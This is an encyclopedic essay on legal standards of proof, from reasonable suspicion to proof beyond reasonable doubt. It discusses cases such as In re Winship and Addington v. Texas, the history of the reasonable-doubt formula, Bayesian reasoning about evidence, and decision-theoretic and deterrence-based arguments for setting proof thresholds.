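# Standards of proof and decisions made without certainty

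## What a standard of proof is and which standards are in use

A standard of proof is a rule about how strong the evidence must be before a court, or another body that settles disputes, treats a disputed fact as established. Courts need such a rule because they decide cases about past events they cannot observe, usually on conflicting evidence. Common-law countries, whose law grew out of the decisions of English judges, use several standards. The lowest applies when a police officer stops someone in the street, and the highest applies to criminal convictions.

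The best-known American account of these rules comes from *In re Winship* (1970), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a twelve-year-old boy accused of going into a locker and taking $112 from a woman's pocketbook. A New York Family Court judge found in 1967 that he had done it, and the Supreme Court's opinion reproduces part of the hearing. The boy's lawyer remarked that the judge was making his finding on a preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary American civil standard. The judge replied, "Well, it convinces me." He then agreed that the proof did not go beyond a reasonable doubt, and pointed out that the state's statute required only a preponderance. He sent the boy to a training school for eighteen months, a term that the court could extend every year until the boy turned eighteen.

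The judge could not find out for certain what had happened at the locker, but he still had to decide. Ross observes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that a court cannot finish its work with a "maybe". In the House of Lords in *In re B (Children)* (2008), Lord Hoffmann said, "There is no room for a finding that it might have happened," and described the law as having only the values 0 and 1. A lecture by the Chief Justice of Victoria, published by the state's Supreme Court (2025), explains that once a court finds a past event more probable than not, it treats the event as certain and awards damages in full. For future events, however, a court can award compensation for a chance, such as an injured worker's 30 per cent chance of promotion.

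### Who loses when doubt remains

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence leaves the judge undecided, and the standard of proof is how much proof that side must supply. Lawyers call this burden the burden of persuasion to distinguish it from the burden of production, which is also called a "burden of proof". The burden of production is a party's duty to bring forward enough evidence for an issue to be considered at all. For instance, a defendant who claims self-defence may have to point to some evidence of it before the prosecution has to disprove it. The burden of production can shift between the parties during a trial, but the burden of persuasion ordinarily stays with the same party.

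The U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) shows that the burden of persuasion can decide a case. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a Maryland boy with learning disabilities, challenged the education plan that the public schools offered him and asked for the cost of a private school. An administrative judge thought the evidence close, placed the burden on the parents and ruled for the schools. A federal court then moved the burden to the schools. The same administrative judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence in "equipoise" (evenly balanced) and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court returned the burden to the party seeking relief, who normally bears it, but remarked that very few cases are so evenly balanced.

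Exact ties may be rarer still. In his lecture *Some Questions of Proof and Probability*, Lord Leggatt (2023), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, doubts that anyone can weigh evidence finely enough to find one. He thinks the burden of proof matters mainly when the evidence is too poor to support a finding either way. He gives the example of the *Popi M*, a ship that sank in the Mediterranean in near perfect weather. The owners blamed a collision with a submarine, which their insurance would cover, and the insurers blamed wear and tear, which it would not. The trial judge thought a collision very improbable, but felt he had to accept it because he had all but ruled out wear and tear. The House of Lords reversed his decision in 1985, holding that he had been free to find that the owners had not proved their case.

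A court can make two kinds of error. It makes a false positive when it finds an untrue allegation proved, such as by convicting an innocent person, and a false negative when it fails to find a true allegation proved, such as by acquitting a guilty person. With the same evidence, a more demanding standard produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

### The standards from lowest to highest

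Reasonable suspicion is the least demanding standard in common use. Ross notes that police in the United Kingdom need reasonable grounds for suspicion before they may stop and search someone. Probable cause is a higher standard. American police need it to arrest a suspect, and it must be based on facts that give a fair probability of crime. Meeting either standard allows an investigation to go further. An error at this stage can lead to an innocent person being searched or held in custody, but convicting that person would still require a trial with a much higher standard.

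Most civil trials use the balance of probabilities, which Americans call preponderance of the evidence. If a court finds it more likely than not that an employer failed to supply required safety equipment, it should hold the employer liable. The word "preponderance" can mislead because it suggests comparing the amount of evidence on each side. Justice John Marshall Harlan sided with critics of that reading in a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winship* decision. The judge has to decide what probably happened, and a good document may be stronger evidence than the testimony of several poor witnesses.

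Clear and convincing evidence is an American standard between the civil and the criminal one. A state must meet it, for example, before permanently ending a parent's rights over a child.

The criminal standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt, and English judges now tell juries that they must be sure of guilt before they convict. The prosecution has to meet this standard on every element of the offence. In a theft case, it must prove both that the accused took the property and that the accused intended to. Because the criminal standard is much harder to meet than the civil one, a criminal court may acquit a defendant of sexual assault and a civil court may later order the same person to pay compensation for it, without either court having misjudged the evidence.

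Continental European systems describe the standard of proof in terms of the judge's state of mind. French criminal courts ask whether judges and jurors have an *intime conviction*, an inner conviction of guilt. German courts decide both civil and criminal cases by their free conviction, so they don't draw the sharp verbal contrast between "probable" and "beyond doubt". Ross considers the different phrasings similarly demanding, at least for criminal cases.

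### The reasons courts give

Later courts have repeated the explanation of standards of proof that Harlan gave in *Winship*. He thought nobody could fairly dispute that a factfinder (the judge or jury deciding what happened) can acquire only a belief, strong or weak, about what probably occurred, or that such beliefs will sometimes be wrong. A standard of proof therefore expresses how confident society wants the factfinder to be before a court acts. The standard also affects the balance between wrong verdicts for one side and wrong verdicts for the other, so Harlan argued that the choice of standard ought to reflect how bad each kind of error is. In a suit over money, he wrote, a wrong verdict for the defendant is generally no more serious than a wrong verdict for the plaintiff. In a criminal case, he thought it "far worse" to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one.

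The majority gave related reasons. The accused may lose his liberty and will certainly bear a stigma if convicted, and the criminal law loses its moral force if people doubt whether the condemned are guilty. New York's highest court had called the difference between the two standards "tenuous", but the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that the trial judge had conceded he might not have made the same finding under the stricter one. It held that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every fact that makes up a crime, and that a child facing years of confinement has the same protection. Justice Black dissented because he found no mention of reasonable doubt in the Constitution and did not trust his colleagues' sense of fairness as a substitute for its text.

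Leggatt defends the civil standard as fair to both litigants. If the claimant's story is true, the claimant has a right to the money, and if it is false, the defendant has a right to keep it, so neither has a better claim to the court's protection from error. Harlan instead compared harms to society. His argument applies more widely, because it implies that a civil case with very unequal stakes needs a higher standard.

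The U.S. Supreme Court's *Addington v. Texas* (1979) is one such case. Frank Addington's mother had asked the state to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. He admitted that he was ill but disputed that he was dangerous, and he argued that Texas should have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. The trial judge had told the jury to require clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence, but the Texas Supreme Court held that a preponderance was sufficient. Chief Justice Burger's opinion rejected both Addington's standard and the Texas Supreme Court's. It found a preponderance too low because a person who may lose his freedom indefinitely should not have to share the risk of error equally with the state. It also found that the criminal standard did not fit, because doctors and relatives keep watching a patient and can get a wrongful commitment reversed, and because a seriously ill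 person whom a court turns away does not simply go free as an acquitted defendant does.

Burger also doubted that a state could ever prove the case for commitment beyond a reasonable doubt, because commitment depends on a psychiatric judgement about illness and future danger, while a criminal trial is about whether the accused did a particular thing. A standard that no honest psychiatrist could meet would in practice abolish commitment. The Court settled on clear and convincing evidence as the constitutional minimum. It acknowledged that it had no directly relevant studies of how the choice of standard affects juries, and it suspected that jurors understood the middle standard least well.

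The U.S. Supreme Court limited this weighing in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025). Sales representatives for a food distributor sued for overtime pay, and the company replied that they were "outside salesmen", whom the overtime law exempts. The company had to prove the exemption, and one federal appeals court, alone among those that had considered the question, required clear and convincing evidence. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough. That standard is the default in American civil litigation because it divides the risk of error roughly equally between the parties. Courts depart from it where a statute or the Constitution requires more, and in rare cases where the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual, such as removing citizenship.

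The workers argued that fair wages serve the public interest and that employers control much of the evidence. The Court replied that both are equally true of employment discrimination cases, where a preponderance suffices. *E.M.D. Sales* suggests that American judges mostly apply an established standard rather than repeat Harlan's comparison of harms for each class of case.

### Moral certainty and reasonable doubt

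People were cautious about convicting on doubtful evidence before the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" came into use. Ross, drawing on the historian Barbara Shapiro, traces the phrase to debates from the seventeenth century onwards, in which philosophers worried that almost nothing outside pure reasoning can be absolutely certain. For everyday matters they proposed "moral certainty", a conviction that satisfies the conscience of someone who has looked at the evidence. The legal phrase gradually developed from that language.

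Lawyers still defend it with a maxim from William Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England*: "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer." Blackstone gave this as a reason to be cautious about presumptive evidence of felony, meaning evidence from which a court must infer guilt. People had already proposed many other ratios, and the idea is at least as old as the passage in Genesis where Abraham bargains over how many righteous people would save Sodom.

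The earliest English trials in which scholars have found the formula date from the 1780s. Gallanis, in *Reasonable Doubt and the History of the Criminal Trial* (2009), opens with Richard Corbett, who stood trial for arson at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, in July 1784. The judge told the jury that a reasonable doubt "ought to decide in favor of the prisoner." (*Winship* repeated a textbook's date of 1798, which is too late.)

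The legal historian James Whitman argues in *The Origins of Reasonable Doubt*, the book that Gallanis was reviewing, that the formula was first meant to make conviction easier, rather than to protect defendants like Corbett, as a modern reader would assume. Early Christian theologians regarded bloodshed as a pollution, and a judge who sentenced someone to death risked his soul. For centuries trial by ordeal, with a priest blessing the hot iron or the cold water, left the judgment to God. In 1215 the Church forbade clergy to take part, and the responsibility fell on judges on the Continent and on jurors in England. Medieval church lawyers taught that a judge in doubt must take the safer path and decline to condemn. English jurors of the late eighteenth century still felt this dread, according to Whitman's summary of his argument for the History News Network, *What Are the Origins of “Reasonable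 Doubt”?* Under the formula, they could convict without risking damnation as long as their doubts were not reasonable. First Things' *The Shadow of a Doubt* links the timing to the American Revolution, which closed the colonies to transported convicts, so that a guilty verdict again carried a greater threat of death.

Gallanis calls the book an important contribution but raises questions about its thesis, which *Convictions*, a review in The New Republic, calls "bold and radical". Other historians explain the formula differently. John Langbein, who studied the same Old Bailey trials, connects it with the arrival of defence lawyers, who began to press juries on the weakness of the prosecution's case. Shapiro's history of moral certainty treats the formula as part of a general change in how educated people thought about evidence. In an older, underlying dispute, Whitman holds that in most early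 trials everyone already knew or strongly suspected the truth, so the difficulty was taking responsibility for the verdict. Historians who think that ordeals and juries existed largely to find facts disagree.

The pamphlets Whitman quotes show that jurors heard terrible warnings about their souls, but they are weaker evidence of why judges chose these words. A rule that lets an anxious juror acquit also protects the prisoner, and the 1784 wording fits either purpose.

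Scholars have studied the civil standard far less. The only history Leggatt knows of traces the first recorded statement of it to 1768, when the barrister Edward Wynne wrote that verdicts follow "the superior weight of evidence." The phrase "balance of probabilities" had become dominant in England by the 1920s. The earliest judgment Leggatt found that expresses the standard numerically, as odds of 51 to 49, dates from 1974.

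### Probability, odds and Bayes' rule

Some judges object to giving a probability to a past event. In a 2013 case about the cause of a fire, Lord Justice Toulson said that nobody can properly speak of a 25 per cent chance that something has happened, because either it has or it has not. Leggatt answers with the example of two coins that someone tosses and hides from view. The probability that both show heads is 25 per cent. If one coin is then uncovered and shows heads, the probability rises to 50 per cent, because the observer has more information even though the coins have not changed. Probability in this sense measures how far the available evidence justifies belief in a claim. It differs from the physical chance of a future event and from the confidence that a particular judge feels.

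Leggatt nevertheless advises judges to avoid figures, since they are seldom based on any measurement. In a lecture for the Supreme Court of Victoria, the Chief Justice goes further and warns that putting a number on reasonable doubt would openly tolerate convicting some percentage of innocent people. That is a reason to be uncomfortable stating a number, but a court that doesn't state one will still convict some innocent people, as Harlan's second proposition implies.

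Even invented figures can expose a mistake in reasoning. In another case Leggatt discusses, a baby's oxygen supply had apparently been turned off in hospital. The judge supposed, for illustration, a 55 per cent probability that someone had turned the tap. If someone had, there was a 60 per cent probability that a student nurse had done it by accident and a 40 per cent probability that the mother had done it deliberately. If he had first treated the turning of the tap as a fact and then asked who was responsible, he would have blamed the nurse. But 60 per cent of 55 per cent is 33 per cent, so on his figures she probably had not done it.

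Reasoning about evidence is often simpler in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 per cent gives odds of 1 to 4. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if a rival claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* gives an example from the legal scholar Richard Lempert. The culprit left type A blood at the scene, the accused has type A blood, and so does half of the suspect population. The probability that the blood at the scene would be type A is 1 if the accused is guilty and 0.5 if he is innocent, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.5, or 2.

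Bayes' rule combines the two quantities:

**odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence**

If the rest of the case put the prior probability of guilt at 20 per cent, the prior odds would be 1 to 4. The blood evidence would double them to 2 to 4, a probability of one in three. Suppose a second piece of evidence is unconnected with blood type and ten times as probable if the accused is guilty as if the accused is innocent. It would raise the odds to 20 to 4, or 5 to 1, a probability of about 83 per cent. If the two pieces of evidence were connected, multiplying their separate ratios would give the wrong answer, because it would count the information they share twice.

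In the example, an innocent man had a 50 per cent probability of matching the blood. Concluding from this that a man who matches has a 50 per cent probability of innocence is a common error, which statisticians call the prosecutor's fallacy. On the blood evidence alone, the probability of his innocence was two in three, because it also depended on the prior odds.

A likelihood ratio also depends on which rival claim one chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits an example to the evidence scholar Ronald Allen. The accused drove to a town on the day of a murder. The prosecution says he went there to kill, and the defence says he went to visit his mother. The drive is equally probable on either story, so the ratio is 1, yet courts admit such evidence. The ratio would be very large if the rival claim were that he never left home.

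## How the costs of two kinds of error set a threshold

Harlan wrote in *Winship* that the choice of standard should reflect how bad each kind of error is, but he did not show how to derive a particular standard from a comparison of harms. The law professor John Kaplan showed how in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968), an article Harlan cited. Decision theory is the study of how to choose when one doesn't know which outcome will follow. The usual method is to multiply the cost of each possible outcome by its probability, then add the products for each option. The sum is the option's expected cost, and the best option is the one with the lowest expected cost.

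### Kaplan's rule

Suppose a juror has heard all the evidence and puts the probability of guilt at p, so that the probability of innocence is 1 − p. If the juror convicts, the only possible mistake is a false positive, and its probability is 1 − p. If the juror acquits, the only possible mistake is a false negative, and its probability is p. Convicting has the lower expected cost when

**(1 − p) × cost of a false positive < p × cost of a false negative**

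Dividing both sides by (1 − p) and by the cost of a false negative gives

**p / (1 − p) > cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative**

The left side is the odds of guilt and the right side is the cost ratio, so the juror should convict when the odds exceed the cost ratio. If R stands for the cost ratio, p must be greater than R × (1 − p). Then p + Rp must be greater than R, and so

**p > R / (1 + R)**

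If the two errors are equally bad, R is 1 and the threshold is 0.5, which is the balance of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) uses a ratio of 9 for a criminal case, which gives a threshold of 0.9. A ratio of 10, the number in Blackstone's maxim, gives 10/11, or about 0.91. The threshold rises slowly at high ratios, so doubling the ratio from 10 to 20 raises it only to about 0.95.

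A cost ratio of 10 means that one false conviction does as much harm as ten false acquittals. Courts may still make more or fewer than ten false acquittals for each false conviction, because the number of errors also depends on who comes to trial and how strong the evidence against them is.

Kaplan did not want judges to read jurors a numerical threshold. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's philosophy of law course notes, *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, he thought a figure such as 0.995 would sound like permission to convict one innocent person in every 200. He also thought the costs of error, and therefore the right threshold, vary with the crime and even with the defendant.

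### Valuing all four outcomes

Kaplan's inequality counts only the costs of mistakes, but a trial can also end in a correct conviction or a correct acquittal, and people may value these too. If each of the four outcomes has a value, convicting is better when

**p × correct conviction + (1 − p) × false conviction > p × false acquittal + (1 − p) × correct acquittal**

Moving the terms with p to one side and the terms with (1 − p) to the other gives

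**p / (1 − p) > (correct acquittal − false conviction) / (correct conviction − false acquittal)**

The top of the fraction is how much better it is to acquit an innocent person than to convict one. The bottom is how much better it is to convict a guilty person than to acquit one.

For example, let a correct acquittal be worth 0, a false acquittal −1 and a false conviction −10, and let v be the value of a correct conviction. The top of the fraction is 0 − (−10), or 10, and the bottom is v − (−1), or v + 1. The odds of guilt must exceed 10/(v + 1), so the threshold probability is 10/(11 + v).

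| Value of a correct conviction | Odds needed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 10 to 1.1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 10 to 2 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 10 to 6 | 0.625 |
| 9 | 10 to 10 | 0.50 |

With v at 0, the result is the same as under Kaplan's rule. A small positive value lowers the threshold slightly, but at +5 the threshold falls to 0.625, which is closer to the civil standard than to the criminal one. Someone can therefore agree with Blackstone that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal and still accept a threshold this low, if they value punishing the guilty highly enough. Valuing correct acquittals raises the threshold. If a correct acquittal is also worth +5, the odds of guilt must exceed 15/6, which puts the threshold at 0.71.

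The four-outcome form can also lead to double counting. A false acquittal is bad mainly because the guilty person escapes a deserved conviction. If the −1 already includes that loss, adding +5 for a correct conviction counts it again. Only the differences between outcomes affect the threshold, so Kaplan's simpler rule gives the right answer as long as "the cost of a false acquittal" means how much worse that outcome is than convicting the same person. A juror asked "How bad is it to let a guilty person go?" may not make that comparison.

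### Why higher stakes do not settle the matter

Judges often defend the criminal standard by pointing to how much the accused may lose, as the *Winship* majority did. The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow, in *Burden of Proof* (2012), objects that high stakes make wrongful acquittals worse too. A wrongful conviction for murder does far more harm than one for shoplifting, but releasing a murderer is also far worse than releasing a shoplifter. If the harm from a wrongful conviction rises from 10 to 1,000 and the harm from a wrongful acquittal rises from 1 to 100, the ratio is still 10 and the threshold is still 0.91.

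A higher threshold for more serious charges is therefore justified only if there is reason to think that the cost of a false conviction grows faster than the cost of a false acquittal. If the costs rose to 1,000 and 20 instead, the ratio would be 50 and the threshold 0.98. The costs may rise this way for some crimes, such as a killing within a family by someone unlikely to kill again, but the seriousness of the charge alone does not show that they do.

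Increasing the sentence for the same crime is different, because the harm of the crime stays the same. The Big Questions' blog post *How to Be Reasonable* (2016) describes a very simple model in which harsher penalties justify a laxer standard. The right standard in this model is the one an average citizen would prefer, given the risks of being wrongly convicted and of becoming a victim of crime. A year in jail deters too little crime to justify convicting an innocent person, while a fifty-year sentence would justify convicting on fairly weak evidence. This conclusion depends on long sentences deterring much more crime than short ones. If they don't, a longer sentence mainly makes a false conviction worse, and the threshold should go up.

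The costs may also vary between defendants. The philosopher Larry Laudan has proposed a lower standard for people with a record of serious crimes, because they are more likely than first offenders to commit further ones if a court wrongly acquits them. He would convict them on clear and convincing evidence, which he puts at a probability of about 0.7. In Kaplan's terms, that is a cost ratio of 7 to 3. Findley (2018) attributes to Laudan the view that the main purpose of criminal justice is to minimise harm, whether the state or a criminal causes it.

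The economist Roger Koppl, in *Comment on Laudan* (2018), accepts that Laudan's proposal follows from Kaplan's rule but thinks it would work badly. Jurors who heard the lower standard would know that the defendant had a record, and they might treat the record as evidence of guilt. If it led them to a prior probability of 0.8, the prior odds would be 4 to 1. A threshold of 0.7 requires odds of only 7 to 3, so they could convict even if the rest of the evidence had a likelihood ratio of 0.58 and so pointed towards innocence. The police would also have a stronger incentive to blame unsolved crimes on people with records, because they would be easier to convict.

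Koppl's first objection is partly to jurors who start with such a high prior probability. If the ordinary criminal standard is 0.9, a jury with a prior of 0.95 could convict on exculpatory evidence under that standard too. His point about the police is harder to answer within Kaplan's framework, which takes the people who come to trial as given.

### The treatment threshold in medicine

*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980), by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, gives a rule for when to treat a patient who may not have the disease. If B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and C is the net harm of treating one who does not, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is greater than C/(B + C). This is the four-outcome rule with different letters. If a drug helps the sick nine times as much as it harms the healthy, the threshold is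 0.1, and most patients whose probability of disease is just above that will not have it.

Pauker and Kassirer also consider a doctor who can order a test that has some risk or cost. There are then two thresholds. Below the lower one the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the higher one the doctor should treat at once, because no likely result would justify waiting. Between them the doctor should test and act on the result. A trial court in a common-law country has much less freedom to seek more evidence, since it must normally decide on what the parties bring.

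Kaplow uses medicine to show how odd legal standards would look elsewhere. Nobody would recommend surgery whenever a disease was more than 50 per cent probable, or say it is better to leave ten sick patients untreated than to operate on one healthy patient, without asking what the disease and the operation do to people. A vaccination can be worthwhile for someone with less than a one in a thousand chance of catching the disease, while a dangerous experimental treatment can be a mistake even for someone with a 90 per cent chance of dying without it.

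However, people may well commit more crimes or break more contracts if courts become less likely to find against them, whereas raising a hospital's treatment threshold does not make people fall ill more often.

### Kaplow's objection

Kaplow thinks this difference undermines the usual explanation of legal standards. Kaplan's rule compares possible verdicts on someone who has already acted. Kaplow asks instead how strong the evidence must be if the aim is to make society as a whole better off, given that people know the standard and adjust their behaviour to it.

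In his basic case, some people have a chance to do something harmful, such as dumping waste in a river. Others have a chance to do something harmless that a court might mistake for it. Each person acts if the private benefit exceeds the expected sanction:

**expected sanction = probability of coming before a court × probability that the court finds against the person × size of the penalty**

If courts start to accept weaker evidence, the second of these probabilities rises for both groups. The change deters some harmful acts, but it also discourages some harmless ones, an effect that Kaplow calls chilling. For instance, a doctor who fears a mistaken finding of malpractice may refuse to take high-risk patients.

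Suppose, in Kaplow's example, that accepting weaker evidence raises the expected sanction for a harmful act from 100 to 110. This deters people who would have gained between 100 and 110 from the act, or about 105 on average. If each act does 300 of harm to others, society is about 195 better off for each one prevented. Suppose the expected sanction for a harmless act also rises, from 10 to 12. The people who now hold back would each have gained about 11, and since nobody benefits from their restraint, society loses about 11 for each act discouraged. On these figures, the weaker requirement is worthwhile as long as it discourages fewer than about eighteen harmless acts for every harmful act it prevents.

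The result also depends on how many people are close to changing their minds. If almost every firm already obeys the law, or almost every firm ignores it because the penalty is trivial, lowering the standard of proof slightly will deter few more of them. At the best standard, a further small change would bring as much benefit from deterrence as harm from chilling.

Whether evidence meets a standard such as the balance of probabilities depends partly on how many guilty and innocent defendants come to court. Kaplow imagines evidence of a certain strength that turns up in 10 per cent of cases where the defendant did the harmful act and 5 per cent of cases where the defendant did not. If 100 cases of each kind come to court, 10 guilty and 5 innocent defendants will face such evidence, so the probability of guilt is two in three. If only 20 guilty defendants come to court, along with the same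 100 innocent ones, the numbers are 2 and 5, and the probability falls to two in seven. A court applying the balance of probabilities would find against the defendant only in the first situation, although the evidence is the same in both and the gain from deterring one more harmful act could be as well.

Kaplow concludes that the best evidence requirement could correspond to any probability of guilt. If an act is extremely harmful, its perpetrators are hard to catch, and few harmless acts resemble it, courts should accept weak evidence. If the harm is slight and many useful activities look similar, courts should demand evidence so strong that defendants are nearly immune.

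### How a stricter standard can produce more mistaken findings

A stricter standard reduces false positives when the set of cases stays the same, but Kaplow describes two ways it could change that set and lead courts to find against more innocent people.

A stricter standard of proof can lower the rate of wrongful penalties but increase their number, because it deters fewer people from harmless activity. Suppose that, under a lax standard, inspectors bring 100 harmless acts before a tribunal each year and the tribunal wrongly penalises 10 of them. A stricter standard cuts the error rate to 5 per cent, but people who had been avoiding the activity now take it up, so 300 harmless acts come before the tribunal and it wrongly penalises 15. (These figures are invented, but the mechanism is Kaplow's.) The extra mistakes are not necessarily a reason to reject the stricter standard, because many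 people now do something useful that they had been afraid to do.

The other applies to crimes such as murder and car theft, where the police investigate after the harm has occurred. A stricter standard weakens deterrence, so more people commit the crime and the police open more investigations, each of which may lead to an innocent suspect. If crime rises enough, courts will convict more innocent people even though each innocent defendant has a better chance of acquittal. Innocent people are also more likely to be victims. Kaplow calls both effects plausible but gives no evidence of how often they occur, and his argument doesn't show that the present criminal standard has either effect.

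He also gives an example of why counting errors can be a poor way to judge a legal system. If the police ticketed parked cars at random and a court upheld each ticket by tossing a coin, drivers would have no reason to pay for parking. None would pay, so every driver the court fined would be guilty. The system would have no false positives, but it would be useless. A system that deterred almost every offence could have a terrible record by the same measure, because nearly everyone who came to court would be innocent.

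Kaplow's objection has much less force where a decision mainly controls what someone may do next, as with zoning permits, professional licences and drug approvals. The authority can use the probability of harm to compare the expected losses from allowing and forbidding the activity, and Kaplow's own condition for the best standard reduces to the four-outcome rule. If forbidding a harmless project loses 20 and forbidding a harmful one saves 60, the authority should refuse permission when the probability of harm exceeds 25 per cent. Prison falls between the two kinds of case because it deters people in advance and also keeps the prisoner from committing crimes outside.

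### Other models of deterrence

The economists Dominique Demougin and Claude Fluet reach a more favourable view of existing standards in *Deterrence versus Judicial Error* (2005). They consider someone who can choose whether to take care. The legal incentive to do so is

**penalty × (probability of liability if careless − probability of liability if careful)**

A court makes this difference as large as possible by finding against the defendant whenever the likelihood ratio for carelessness over care is above 1. Demougin and Fluet argue that the civil standard in common-law countries, combined with rules that exclude some kinds of evidence, comes close to this rule and so gives people the strongest reason to behave well. Courts in civil-law countries, such as France and Germany, require a higher though less precise degree of conviction in civil cases. That makes sense if the aim is also to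 avoid mistaken judgments for their own sake, even if incentives are weaker as a result.

Kaplow replies that their result covers a very special case, in which mistaken liability does no harm except to make careful behaviour less attractive, and no one gives up a useful activity for fear of it. A test based only on the likelihood ratio also leaves out the prior probability, so it can favour a claimant whose story is probably false. It therefore differs from the balance of probabilities as judges usually explain it.

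The same formula is awkward for criminal law because it implies that convicting the innocent and failing to convict the guilty weaken deterrence equally, which gives no reason to prefer one error to the other. Suppose courts convict 80 per cent of people who commit a crime and 5 per cent of innocent people who come under suspicion, a gap of 75 points. The gap would fall to 70 points if courts convicted 10 per cent of the innocent suspects, or if they convicted only 75 per cent of the guilty. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested the prediction in an experiment where participants could steal from one another and faced different risks of each error. Both errors led to more stealing, but wrongful punishment had the larger effect. If people outside the laboratory behave in the same way, even someone who cared only about preventing crime would have some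 reason to lean towards protecting the innocent.

Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) observe that many economic models arrive at a strict criminal standard only because they give false convictions more weight on moral grounds. They offer an economic reason based on the cost of punishment, since the state pays to imprison an innocent person but not to release a guilty one. Kaplow doubts that costly punishment always favours a stricter standard, because letting more guilty people go may increase crime, and the state could then have more prisoners to pay for.

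### Effects on the rest of the system

In *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015), the legal scholar Daniel Epps makes the related criticism that defenders of Blackstone's maxim compare one false conviction with one false acquittal and overlook how a strong preference for acquittal affects the rest of the criminal justice system. If the public believes that courts convict only when guilt is very clear, it may support harsher sentences and take less interest in prisoners who say they are innocent. An acquittal also does less to clear a person's name if everyone knows that courts acquit many guilty people. Innocent defendants might therefore gain less from the maxim than they appear to, and some might lose. The strength of this argument depends on how public opinion would respond to a different standard, which is very hard to test.

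The economist Robin Hanson, in *What Priority The Innocent?* (2024), tried to calculate how much people care about punishing the innocent. He divides the total loss from crime and punishment into three parts:

**L = C + I + P**

C is the loss from crime, including what people spend on avoiding it and what the state spends on catching criminals. I is the cost of inflicting punishment, and P is the harm that punishment does to those who receive it. If S is what that harm would be if everyone punished were guilty, F is the fraction who are innocent, and H is how many times worse it is to punish an innocent person than a guilty one, then

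**P = S × ((1 − F) + H × F)**

Hanson then imagines a reform that cuts C, I and S by some small percentage but raises F by R times that percentage. The value of R at which someone would be indifferent to the reform should reveal that person's H. He derives

**H = 1/(R × F) × (1 + C/(I + P)) × (1 + I/P)**

and takes the inputs from polls. Respondents would accept a ratio R of about one fifth and thought that 2 per cent of convicted people are innocent. They put C at 17 times the sum of I and P, and I about equal to P. The three factors are then 250, 18 and 2, and their product is 9,000, which Hanson gives as about 10,000. He calls this figure "crazy high". Another poll that he cites found people willing to release only about eight guilty criminals to save one innocent person from conviction.

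His calculation does not support the figure. He derives the formula by treating P and S as roughly equal because F is small, but they are roughly equal only if H × F is small, and on his numbers it is 180. The trade-off he describes also has no point of indifference if R is one fifth. A reform that reduced all punishment by 10 per cent and raised the innocent share of those punished by 2 per cent, from 2 to 2.04 per cent, would reduce the total suffering of innocent people by about 8 per cent. It would also reduce every other loss, so someone who wanted to minimise L would accept it however large H was. The respondents who refused such trades were either confused by the question or objecting to something outside the model.

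Hanson suspects self-interest. He thinks most people are confident that they will neither commit nor suffer a crime, so they see a false accusation as their most likely encounter with the criminal law. A reader of his blog replied that the state itself commits a wrong when it punishes an innocent person, and that this wrong cannot be traded off against crimes the state fails to prevent. The polls are consistent with both explanations.

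### What the calculations leave out

A practical objection to all of these models is that nobody knows the numbers they require. Kaplow concedes that the facts his approach needs are hard to find and vary from one kind of case to another. To apply it to fraud, a legislature would have to estimate how many fraudsters a weaker standard of proof would deter and how many honest businesses it would frighten off. He answers that the balance of probabilities needs almost the same information. To know what strength of evidence makes guilt more probable than not, one must know how many guilty and innocent people come to court, which depends on how both groups respond to the law. His approach adds only the size of the harm, which courts already estimate when they set damages.

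Kaplow's answer works better for someone designing rules than for a judge. A judge can use the documents, the witnesses and ordinary knowledge of how people behave to form a rough view of whether a particular story is likely, but has nothing in the courtroom to help estimate how many strangers would commit fraud if the standard were slightly lower. Kaplow presents his alternatives as thought experiments and does not propose that courts adopt them.

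The other main objection is that a defendant has claims that do not depend on what is best overall. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes warn that a decision rule based on costs could recommend convicting someone known to be innocent. In the four-outcome formula, this would happen if the public benefits of a conviction, such as ending a riot, made a false conviction better overall than a correct acquittal. Giving false convictions a very large cost makes that result less likely but does not rule it out. Many people think the state may never punish a person it knows to be innocent, so they would reject the calculation whatever numbers it used.

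Kaplow's approach raises a similar difficulty in ordinary cases. Under it, the evidence a court needs against one defendant would depend on how easily other people could be deterred from the same crime. The defendant could reasonably object that this has nothing to do with whether he did it. Kaplow cites the evidence scholar Mike Redmayne as taking this side in civil cases, because Redmayne treats a standard's effect on the number of accidents as irrelevant to the rights of the two parties in court.

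Kaplow replies that the people a weak deterrent fails to protect are innocent too. He quotes the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked whether citizens have more to fear from the mistakes of the courts or from the crimes that follow when a guilty person goes free. That comparison gives the victims of future crimes the same standing as the defendant. Those who disagree think the defendant has a special claim because the court is about to act against him in particular, for something he may not have done.

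## How a threshold turns into wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals

At a given threshold for conviction, the ratio of false acquittals to false convictions depends on how many of the defendants are guilty and on how well the evidence separates them from the innocent ones. DeKay showed in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) that if juries convict only when guilt is at least 91 per cent probable, the ratio can take any value, and false convictions can even outnumber false acquittals. People often mistakenly infer from Blackstone's maxim that this threshold would lead courts to acquit ten guilty people for every innocent person they convict.

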